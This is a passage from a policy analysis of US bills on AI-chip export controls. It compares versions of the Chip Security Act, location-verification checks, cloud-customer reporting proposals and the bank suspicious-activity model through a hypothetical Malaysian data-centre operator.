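The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Act on 26 March 2026. Its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the security mechanisms but not the reporting duty. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that, according to a release from the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chip manufacturers would have to share credible information about potential diversion.

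Read literally, this moves the duty from licence holders to manufacturers. The wording may just be loose, because chip and server makers apply for many of the licences. The difference matters to a cloud operator, which makes no chips but may hold a licence.

The next version was Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June and written for the current defence bill. It changes what triggers a report. Commerce would have a year to issue a final rule, which "may include" a requirement to inform BIS whenever security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The rule would allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds.

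The 2025 wording required a company to report when it had some evidence that a chip was in the wrong place. The June wording would also require a report when the company lacked evidence that the chip was outside the forbidden locations. This works much better for missing servers like the 12 in the Johor example, because nobody can say where they are or confirm that they are not in China.

The June wording is narrower in another respect. Nothing has to be reported if a location check shows that a missing server is in Kuala Lumpur with a buyer the licence doesn't mention, because the check has confirmed that the server is not in China. The 2025 wording would have covered the wrong location and the wrong user. Neither wording covers forbidden remote use. The June amendment directs Commerce to study mechanisms for detecting whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the mechanisms it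 requires only have to detect diversion.

The biggest weakness of the June amendment is the word "may", which would let the Secretary issue a rule without a reporting duty. The 2025 text required the Secretary to impose one. The amendment also doesn't specify who would report. Commerce would first have to ask the public how to clarify the "categories of persons subject to this requirement" and the procedures for submitting notifications.

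| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version, as the Select Committee described it | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Commerce impose a duty to report? | Yes | Yes | No, it "may" |
| Who reports | Holders of a US licence or other authorization | Chip manufacturers | Whoever Commerce names |
| Trigger | Wrong location, wrong user, tampering or attempted tampering | Potential diversion | Failure to confirm that a chip is not in a destination of concern, including cases with evidence of tampering |
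| Standard of evidence | Credible information | Credible information | The failed check is enough |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | Not described | After a reasonable time to verify or repair, which Commerce would set |
| Recipient | The head of BIS | Not described | BIS |
| Penalty | No clause of its own | Not described | The penalties in ECRA |

In a law journal note published in April, Shao (2026) criticised the Act for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms, and warned that it could harm the US chip industry without achieving its security aims. The June amendment partly addresses the complaint about enforcement by treating any violation of the section, or of a rule issued under it, as a violation of ECRA, which can mean prison for a deliberate offence. The maximum civil fine depends on a fixed sum and on the value of the transaction. The fixed sum would apply to a failure to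 write to BIS, but it isn't obvious what the transaction would be in that case.

The amendment also leaves open whether a company that files a mandatory report can still earn credit for voluntary disclosure. This problem is less serious under the June trigger than it would have been under the 2025 one. A company that reports a failed check is only telling BIS that it can't confirm where a chip is, so it can file before it knows whether anyone broke the law. The amendment contains no safe harbour for such reports and no protection for employees who make them.

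### The Senate and final versions

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-July, a news item that Sen. Banks's office reposted as *Tech* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senators managing the bill. By November the Act was in the Senate version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

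Press descriptions give some idea of the final text. Eastland wrote that Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements by companies and signal-based checks as the permitted options. Both descriptions fit the broader list of mechanisms that appeared in July 2025 and remained in the June 2026 amendment. Neither fits the original bill, which required location verification in every case.

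Neither description mentions a duty to report. The final text could require one, permit one or leave it out. Readers can check whether any reporting clause says Commerce "shall" or "may" impose the duty, whether it names operators, and whether information from people triggers the duty as well as failed checks.

### Would the Johor operator have to report?

Under the May 2025 bill, the Johor operator would have no duty to report the missing servers or the altered labels as long as it holds no licence. It bought its servers without one, so it never received an authorization and never filed an application that named a location or a user.

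If the purchase had needed a licence, the seller would usually have applied for it, making the seller the licence holder and the operator only the recipient named in the application. The seller would have to report credible information about the 12 servers, but the bill would not require the operator to give the seller any, though a contract or a licence condition might. Without either, the operator could withhold what it knew, and the seller could truthfully say it had received no information.

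The operator is clearly covered only if it holds the licence itself. In that case, it would have to report promptly, because the stock-take gives it credible information that the servers are not at the address in the application, and the altered labels suggest tampering. The manager's instruction to drop the matter would not remove this duty, since US law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company.

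The November 2026 rule would make this more common. The operator rents 800 chips to a customer with a Chinese parent, so it needs a licence of its own to continue after 17 February 2027. But the May 2025 bill ties the duty to "the product" that the licence covers. If the 12 missing servers came from the part of the site that other customers use, the operator could argue that its licence does not cover those servers.

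The June 2026 amendment makes the licence much less important. It requires a security mechanism for any covered chip that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, whether or not a licence was necessary. An operator without a licence would have to report if Commerce included the duty in its rule and applied it to operators. If Commerce applied the duty only to exporters, even an operator with a licence might not have to report.

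The amendment also doesn't clearly require mechanisms for chips exported before the rule existed, such as the Johor servers, which left the United States in 2025. The requirement could apply to them if they were later transferred within Malaysia, and US export law counts some changes of use as transfers. Otherwise the servers wouldn't need a mechanism, so there would be no check for them to fail.

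| Version | Operator holds no licence | Seller holds the licence | Operator holds the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill and the two 2025 drafts | No duty | Seller must report, operator need not | Operator must report |
| March 2026 version, if "manufacturers" is exact | No duty on the operator | No duty on the operator | No duty on the operator |
| June 2026 amendment | Only if Commerce creates the duty, names operators and covers these chips | Same | Same |

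So none of these versions clearly requires the operator in the original Johor example to report. The 2025 texts exclude that operator, and the June amendment leaves the decision to Commerce.

The amendment gives BIS another way to get the information. BIS could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require details from anyone involved in activities such as a chip's sale, distribution, physical security or oversight. An operator that guards the servers seems to be covered, although the clause refers to chips "being exported", which may limit it to the time of delivery. In 2025 this power applied only to licence holders. The Johor operator would have to admit the gap or lie, but only if BIS asked it for an updated list.

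### How a location check works

The most discussed mechanism checks a chip's location by measuring signal delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains it, drawing on Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a signal to the chip. The chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity, which modern AI chips can already produce, and the server measures how long the response took.

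As with Fleet Intelligence, the speed of signals in optical fibre turns that time into a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. If a chip in Johor responds after 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres from the server, which rules out mainland China. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond.

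Now suppose the same chip responds after 30 milliseconds. It could be up to 3,000 kilometres from the landmark server, and Shenzhen is within that range. But the chip may not have moved, because a congested network or a detour in the cable route could also delay the response. The check can only prove that a chip is near the server, not that it is far away. In the terms of the June amendment, the check has failed to confirm that the chip isn't in China.

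A chip may also fail to respond. It may be broken or switched off, or a software update may have disrupted the check. The operator may have sent it for repair or moved it to a building with a different connection. Someone may also have smuggled it out of the country or interfered with the check. These causes can look the same from the landmark server, so telling them apart usually requires someone on site to find the machine, compare its electronic identity with the purchase records and ask who last handled it.

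An on-site inventory can fail in similar ways. A server may seem to be missing because of a clerical error, and a serial number may be wrong because someone mistyped it. But the person taking the inventory is on site and can often settle the question the same day.

### False alarms and the time to report

False alarms largely determine whether a duty based on failed checks would work. Suppose that landmark servers check each of the Johor operator's 2,000 chips once a day, and that one check in 1,000 fails for harmless reasons. These are invented figures, but they show the scale of the problem:

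2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year

For a million chips in many countries, the same rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Transformer called BIS's resources "extremely constrained", so it couldn't investigate most of these alarms. If every failure required a report, companies would probably automate the filing, and a report about a stolen server would look like all the others.

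This is why the June amendment allows time to verify or repair. If staff resolve 95 percent of the false alarms within that time, the Johor operator would file about 36 reports a year, and the million chips would generate about 50 a day. That is still a lot, but BIS could sort them because real diversion tends to look different. Broken chips fail one at a time in different places, while the 96 chips in twelve stolen servers all stop responding together and permanently.

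A long reporting deadline makes diversion harder to investigate. Even a fast report would rarely stop the shipment, because a flight from Singapore to Shenzhen takes about four hours and a smuggler could get a server to China before almost any practical deadline. A fast report would mainly help investigators, who need to see camera footage before the site deletes it and question the driver while he can still remember the address. After a week they would usually still have some evidence to work with, but after three months much of it may be gone.

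Operators should probably get a week or two to repair an isolated fault, but only a day or two when a whole server disappears or someone finds altered labels. Staff who can see that a machine is gone don't need weeks to repair its mechanism. The June amendment would let Commerce set separate deadlines like these, because it leaves the length of the "reasonable time" to the department. But it mentions evidence of tampering in the same sentence as ordinary failures, so Commerce could also give both the same long period.

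The wording also affects whether an employee's report can start the duty. Under the 2025 versions, a technician who reports an empty rack gives her company credible information, which could start the duty to report if the company holds a licence. Under the June amendment, the duty would start when a mechanism fails. If the operator relies on a yearly inventory and she notices the empty rack two months after the last one, no mechanism has failed yet. Her report about the labels might still count as evidence of tampering, but the amendment doesn't make this clear. A rule that covered both failed checks and credible information from any source would close this gap.

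### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have technical experts in industry and at NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the proposals before Congress prescribed anything.

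Supporters think the industry's own statements undermine the objection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also objects to the trade associations' demand for validation at global scale before the Act takes effect, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

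Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do what the Act requires, according to Infobae. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is weak evidence on its own because he has an interest in the outcome, but he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he was unlikely to misunderstand a technical answer. Independent experts had also told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence at some foreign data centres also makes his account more plausible.

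It therefore no longer seems defensible to call a basic location check infeasible, though the objection that it is untested has more merit. A prototype shows that a check can work, but not how often it would fail for harmless reasons on hundreds of thousands of chips behind different networks and firewalls. Commerce needs to know that failure rate to set a sensible deadline for reports, and a trial in a few countries could measure it.

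The later versions of the Act also address much of the association's complaint. The June amendment allows an inventory to serve as the mechanism and does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a "kill switch", so a company could comply without any on-chip feature. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

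Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade. If both are right, these checks are better value than sending inspectors, which weakens the objection about cost, although industry has resisted them more than any other mechanism.

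Nvidia has also questioned the need for new measures. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's central estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power, but Nvidia was referring only to known diversion. The Act is meant to uncover diversion that remains undetected.

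### Predictable inspections and long deadlines

The Act's flexibility makes compliance easier but also weakens the Act. Under the June amendment, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" can serve as the security mechanism. The audits can be announced in advance, and the auditor does not have to be independent or check that the machines run. In the Super Micro case, people allegedly filled storage sites with dummy machines before inspections. An inspector who arrives on a known date and only counts boxes might find nothing missing, so there would be no failed check to report.

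Infrequent audits also delay the report. If an operator counts its servers once a year and some disappear at a random time between counts, the next count is on average six months away. A daily location check would reveal the loss within about a day.

Under the amendment, US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries could avoid outside inspections by periodically attesting that all their chips are accounted for, provided they keep secure control of the chips from operation to disposal. This is reasonable for a large cloud company that runs its own data centres and has a lot to lose. But the accuracy of an attestation still depends on honest staff and on managers who want to hear bad news.

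Commerce could fix much of this in its rule, because the amendment allows different mechanisms for different regions and parties. For example, Commerce could require daily location checks and surprise inspections in Malaysia, and accept yearly attestations from an American company in Norway. Cotton acknowledged in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof", and a combination of checks would be harder to prepare for than any one of them. But if these choices are left to Commerce, a future Secretary could choose the weakest combination.

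The Act would also take a long time to have any effect. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the possible mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with or without a duty to report | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
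| First assessment of improved mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Period for requiring those improvements | Up to 2 more years | 31 December 2030 |

Agencies sometimes miss such deadlines. Even if Commerce met them all, nobody would have to report under the Act in 2027 unless the department finished early. The original bill would have imposed the duty within 180 days, by the end of June 2027 on the same assumption.

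A year is defensible for the technical part, given the uncertainty about false alarms. It is harder to defend for the duty to report servers that a company already knows are missing, since that needs no new technology. Congress could have required companies to start reporting diversion or tampering based on credible information within a few months, and to start reporting failed checks once the mechanisms worked.

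According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. A diverted chip might then become useless, whereas the Chip Security Act would only help officials find out that it was gone. The licence requirement would also let the US government, or the chip's designer, shut down data centres in other countries, so foreign buyers would have good reason to resist it.

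### Notice of large transfers

A separate proposal from 2025 would have required notice to BIS of foreign transfers of more than 100 controlled items. The transfer itself would trigger the duty, without any suspicion or location check. BIS would learn where large batches of chips had gone after their first sale, which it often can't see today. If an operator claimed to have sold its missing servers to another company, BIS could check whether notice had been given.

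The proposal would work well for an ordinary resale. Suppose the Johor operator sold 50 servers with 400 chips to a company in Thailand. Under the May 2025 bill, an operator without a licence would not have to report the sale. With a notice, BIS would know about the sale and could ask the buyer whether the servers had arrived.

The notice requirement would do little about theft or smuggling, because someone secretly sending servers to China won't report it. It could also miss large transfers. The 12 servers missing in Johor contain 96 chips, so their transfer would fall just below the 100-item limit even if every chip counted as an item. If each server counted as one item, the operator could transfer 100 servers with 800 chips without giving notice. The rule would need to define an item by its chips or computing power, and to add up repeated transfers.

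The proposal and the Act would work better together. BIS could use transfer notices to keep the record of locations and users that the Act allows, and a failed check or an inventory would reveal errors in it. Officials would never learn about the 12 servers in Johor from the notices alone, but without the notices they might spend weeks investigating servers that an operator had lawfully sold.

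## A bill to make cloud companies report customers, and the bank model

The Chip Security Act concerns missing hardware and would not make cloud companies report customers who rent chips they shouldn't have access to. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, announced a bill about such customers. The announcement did not make clear whether cloud companies would have to report them or would only be allowed to.

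### Two versions of the Gottheimer–Moolenaar bill

Moolenaar said the bill would require cloud platforms to protect national security by "simply verifying the identity of their users", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Four days later, Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described compulsory know-your-customer rules. But the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) described the bill as letting providers "voluntarily report suspected misuse" to the Commerce Department.

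The bill they introduced on 30 June, H.R. 9546, fits Gottheimer's description. According to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), it is meant to provide "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", and it amends the Stored Communications Act, the privacy law that restricts what cloud providers may disclose. The compulsory rules come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a draft that Gottheimer's staff had prepared by 11 January.

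| | January 2026 draft | Cloud Security Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | US providers of rented computing infrastructure | Providers covered by the Stored Communications Act |
| Which customers | Must identify all foreign customers | No identity checks, by Gottheimer's account |
| What goes to the government | The identity check of any customer associated with a "specified foreign entity" | Suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, if the provider chooses |
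| Recipient | The intelligence agencies and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | The Commerce Department |
| Deadline for a report | None; Commerce would write rules within 180 days | None, since reports are voluntary |
| Safe harbour | None | An exception to one privacy law |

The January draft borrows its definition of a specified foreign entity from the tax code. The definition covers companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies they control, and most citizens of those countries. The June bill uses the same term and also refers to the tax code, so its definition is probably the same. Under the January draft, a Chinese student in Singapore who rented one chip for an afternoon could have ended up in a report to the intelligence agencies. The title mentions training AI models, but the reporting clause sets no minimum amount of computing power and requires no suspicion.

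The draft also leaves out BIS as a recipient, although BIS would have to enforce any chip rule the customer had broken. It defines US providers only as "United States IaaS providers" (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out servers), which leaves unclear whether a Malaysian subsidiary of an American company counts.

The June bill avoids most of these problems by requiring much less. A provider that suspects a customer could tell Commerce, but it could also stay silent to keep the customer.

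Neither version seems likely to become law in 2026. The Cloud Security Act was not among the three chip bills that Eastland listed in the defence package on 4 December, and bills that haven't passed lapse when Congress ends in early January. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

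### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The January draft revived an older idea. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers under false names. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Commerce combined the two requirements in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

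US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes, collecting each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and verifying who really owned the account. A provider would also have had 15 days to report to Commerce a transaction in which a foreign customer trained, or could train, a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks, even if there was no sign of wrongdoing.

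Cloud companies objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and said foreign customers could switch to providers outside the United States. The last objection was strong, because the proposal covered American companies and their resellers but not an independent operator in Johor. Chinese customers could have rented from such an operator without breaking any rule.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. Trump's own 2021 order still supported the identity checks. But a year after the revocation, Gottheimer's draft would have told Commerce to write rules on the same subject, which suggests that the 2024 proposal had not taken effect. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule are based on export law instead, and they apply to foreign operators through the chips those operators buy.

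### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed a different bill on cloud customers, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It would let BIS control remote access the way it controls exports. eeNews Europe describes remote access under the bill as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the hardware is.

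Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that BIS could require a licence if the use might pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. This would give the November 2026 rule a stronger legal basis, because BIS could regulate the rental itself instead of treating it as a transfer of the chip. The law firm Latham & Watkins says BIS has spent 15 years trying to clarify how export controls apply to cloud computing.

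A power to require licences is different from a duty to report. An operator applies for a licence before providing the service, and the application covers customers it is willing to name to BIS. A report on a suspicious customer would concern one that has lied to the operator or later changed its behaviour. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wants customer checks by cloud providers as well as a ban on access.

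The Senate had not passed the bill by late November 2026. It may no longer need to, because the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, has its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, according to Eastland. Nvidia has warned its customers about the Remote Access Security Act and stopped selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The Johor operator, at 40 percent, could still buy from Nvidia under that policy.

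### How banks report suspicious customers

None of these measures requires a cloud company to report a customer it suspects of wrongdoing. US banks have had such a duty for decades under the Bank Secrecy Act. They send their suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

A bank must file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Smaller payments can count together towards the $5,000. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can't avoid the duty by ignoring what its own records show. It must also run a monitoring programme to look for suspicious transactions. The reporting clause in the 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act contained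 no such duty to look.

The bank must file its report within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts. It gets another 30 days if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as an ongoing money-laundering scheme, it must telephone the authorities immediately. The report describes who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank found it suspicious.

A bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. On 2 September 2026, the agencies that supervise banks clarified the limits of this ban. A bank may discuss the underlying transactions with the customer and ask where the money came from, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties*. It may also say that it is closing the account because of suspicious activity, as long as it doesn't reveal that it has filed or will file a report.

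In return, the bank gets a broad safe harbour. A customer can't sue the bank or its employees for making a report, or for failing to warn the customer about it, even if a contract promised confidentiality. US courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to qualify. The safe harbour doesn't protect a bank from the government if the bank took part in the crime.

The system already covers some chip smuggling. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS jointly asked banks to watch for payments connected with the evasion of export controls on Russia, and in November 2023 they extended the request to evasion of export controls worldwide. Their notices list warning signs, such as a new company that suddenly buys controlled goods or a customer that won't name the end user. Banks put a specific keyword in the report so that BIS can find it among millions of others. The payments that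 EarthMade allegedly received from two Malaysian shipping companies would have been a good reason to file such a report.

### Do the reports help?

Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. No agency can investigate that many, but investigators who already have a name can search the reports for it.

How useful these reports appear depends on the measure. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of staff at six law enforcement agencies. More than 72 percent had used bank reports, including routine reports on large cash transactions, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, law enforcement had followed up on about 4 percent of suspicious activity reports at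 the median bank. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without telling the bank, so the 4 percent figure probably understates the reports' usefulness. Both results are consistent with a database that is valuable even though most individual reports don't help an investigation.

Fear of penalties explains part of this. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, partly for failing to monitor and report suspicious transactions. An unnecessary report costs a bank almost nothing. In the economist Előd Takáts's model, published in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), banks that face very high fines report even transactions they consider harmless, until the reports no longer help the government choose whom to investigate.

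The reasoning is simple. If a report costs c to prepare, a missed one leads to a fine F, and p is the chance that staying silent will lead to that fine, a bank that only wants to save money will report whenever:

p × F > c

Suppose a report costs the bank $500 and the fine is $1 million. The bank will report whenever p is above 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Doubling the fine would halve that threshold and produce still weaker reports. Takáts therefore proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage them from filing the weakest ones.

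FinCEN has tried to reduce the paperwork. In October 2025 it told banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file. A larger overhaul was still a proposal in October 2026. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate about whether it would improve supervision or just weaken it.

The export notices seem to have worked better than the general system. FinCEN's review of their first year found a few hundred reports on suspected evasion of the Russia controls, covering nearly $1 billion in transactions, and BIS can read that many. The list of warning signs and the keyword probably helped, because banks knew what BIS wanted and BIS knew where to look. A duty on cloud operators should copy the list and the keyword first.

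### What an operator sees without reading customer data

A bank sees the payments it has to judge, while a cloud operator rents out machines and usually promises not to look at what customers do on them. It still knows a lot from running the business:

- how many chips each customer rents, and for how long
- who signed the contract and who pays the bills
- the internet addresses from which people log in
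- how much power the servers draw and how much data they exchange

The number of chips is the most reliable of these. An operator can calculate a customer's total TPP from its own invoices, without opening the customer's files. It can be fairly confident about ownership if the customer produces company records, but less so if the customer is a shell company or rents the capacity to others. A login from Singapore may come from someone in Beijing using a VPN.

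An operator can get some idea of what a customer's chips are doing from power and network data. When the customer trains a large model, hundreds of chips tend to run near full load for weeks and exchange data constantly. When it serves a finished model to the public, the load usually rises and falls with the time of day. But the operator can't tell from these patterns what the model is for. During training, a recommender system, which the November 2026 rule exempts, can look much like a chatbot. To tell them apart, the operator would have to read the customer's code or data, or ask what the model is for and compare the answer with the products the customer sells.

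So a duty to report works well for amounts and adequately for identities, but poorly for uses. An operator that had to report every "suspicious" training run would either guess or report them all. It would make more sense to require reports on specific facts, such as:

- a customer that refuses to name its ultimate parent
- payment from a company with no connection to the contract
- several customers that share an owner and together exceed the threshold
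- a claim to the recommender exemption that contradicts what the customer sells

The bank's $5,000 threshold would be far too low. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 800 chips cost $1,600 an hour, and the Johor customer would pass $5,000 in just over three hours. A threshold in TPP would be better because the export rules limit computing power. It should be below the 12 million TPP at which a licence becomes necessary, perhaps at half of that. Otherwise, customers could split their rentals among several operators without appearing in a report. If BIS received reports from ten operators about the same Chinese customer, it could at least see the total. The rentals might still be lawful under the November rule, but BIS would know that the rule had a gap to close.

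### What an operator may disclose

Under the Stored Communications Act, a US cloud provider that serves the public may not give the content of a customer's stored data to anyone without a legal exception. It also may not voluntarily give records about the customer, such as names and payment details, to the US government. Congress Docket's *NDO Fairness Act* summarises the prohibition in similar terms. The House Select Committee on China says providers face "extraordinary legal risks" if they disclose such material.

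That is somewhat overstated. The Act already allows disclosure if the customer consents, which a provider can arrange in its contract. It also has exceptions for protecting the provider's own rights and for emergencies that threaten someone's life, and it doesn't stop a provider from answering a valid court order. The ban on disclosing records applies only to disclosures to government, so an American operator could apparently tell Nvidia that a Chinese customer rents 800 chips but, without consent, could not volunteer the same fact to BIS. The Cloud Security Act would remove this oddity.

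A provider that used the bill's narrow safe harbour would not violate the Stored Communications Act, but the customer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality clause, unless the final text blocked such claims, as bank law does. Congress has already combined a reporting duty with legal protection for internet companies, which must report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services. The law exempts these reports from the Act's ban on disclosure and shields the companies from most lawsuits, but it doesn't require them to search for the material. A law on cloud reporting could treat customers' content the same way but require operators to check their own invoices and ownership records.

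US law can't solve the whole problem for a foreign operator. The Stored Communications Act probably doesn't govern a Malaysian company that serves a Singaporean customer from Johor, so the operator has little need for an exception to it. Malaysia's data protection law covers information about individuals, which makes the number of chips a company rents less sensitive than the names of the people who log in. The main obstacle is the operator's contract with its customer. If it requires confidentiality under Malaysian or Singaporean law, a court there doesn't have to accept a safe harbour that Congress created.

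Before signing a contract, a cloud operator should reserve the right to disclose the customer's ownership, payment and usage records to export-control authorities. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* also advises data centres to use contract terms to prepare for rule changes. Adding a disclosure right to existing contracts is harder, but a customer's refusal gives the operator a reason to ask questions.

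### Warning the customer by cutting off service

A bank that files a report can usually keep the account open while investigators trace the money. The police sometimes ask it to, but it may refuse. National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* points out that the September 2026 statement doesn't stop banks from closing accounts over legitimate concerns.

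An operator has less time to wait. Thirty days on 800 H100 chips amount to 576,000 chip-hours:

800 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 576,000

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for China. A customer could do about a fifth of that work between the operator first suspecting it and a reporting deadline like the one for banks, then copy the results home. Continuing the service may also be illegal, because the operator needs a licence above 12 million TPP whether or not it has filed a report.

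But cutting the customer off at once would warn it. The customer could then delete its data, move to another operator and close the shell company that had signed the contract. Even if the operator gave a truthful explanation that didn't mention a report, the customer would learn that somebody had noticed.

A reporting rule for operators would need to settle this conflict explicitly. For example, an operator could report within three days and continue the service for up to ten more if BIS asked it to in writing. BIS would have to promise not to treat those days as a violation. If BIS didn't reply, the operator could suspend the service and cite the public licence rules as its reason. Ten more days of access is a real drawback, so BIS should ask for it only when it has a serious chance of identifying the people behind the account.

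Secrecy can also harm an innocent customer, who can't correct a mistake that nobody has told it about. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, has proposed a "data proxy" for investigations in which the government demands cloud data in secret. The proxy would learn of the demand and could defend the customer's rights in court without notifying the customer. A similar proxy might suit long investigations of cloud customers, but it would be too slow for a decision about the next ten days. A short limit on secrecy would protect most customers with less effort.

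### The 800-chip customer in Johor

In the Johor test case, the customer with the Chinese parent has 12.67 million TPP. None of the bills on cloud customers would require the operator to report that customer.

| Proposal | The operator as described | The same operator if it were American |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's January 2024 proposal | Covered only if it resells a US provider's service | Identify the customer; report within 15 days if it trains a large model that could help cyberattacks |
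| Gottheimer's January 2026 draft | No duty | Identify the customer and send the result to the intelligence agencies and CISA |
| Cloud Security Act | No duty and little need for the exception | May tell Commerce if it suspects misuse |
| Remote Access Security Act | A licence, if BIS requires one; no duty to report suspicions | The same |

A bank-style duty that applied to foreign operators would not automatically require a report on this customer either. Having a Chinese parent company isn't suspicious, a rental that predates the November rule can lawfully continue until 17 February 2027, and nothing connects the customer with the missing servers.

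Suppose that in January 2027 the operator asks the customer to confirm its parent company and say what it uses the chips for. The customer answers that it runs only a recommender system, although its website advertises a chatbot, and then asks to move 400 chips to a new company with the same director. The operator would then have specific grounds for a report, all from correspondence and public sources. It could give BIS the ownership records, the request to split the account and the number of chips without handing over any of the customer's data.

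If the operator instead keeps renting out all 800 chips after 17 February without a licence, the operator itself commits the violation. A safe harbour modelled on the one for banks would protect the operator from the customer's lawsuit but not from BIS enforcement, and the operator would need to consider a voluntary self-disclosure.

Because the limit is published, the operator can also act without revealing that it has filed a report. It can tell the customer that it has no licence and must take back 43 chips to stay below the limit. Every customer with a Chinese parent would get the same answer, so the reduction would not reveal any suspicion.

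## Malaysia's duty to notify the authorities

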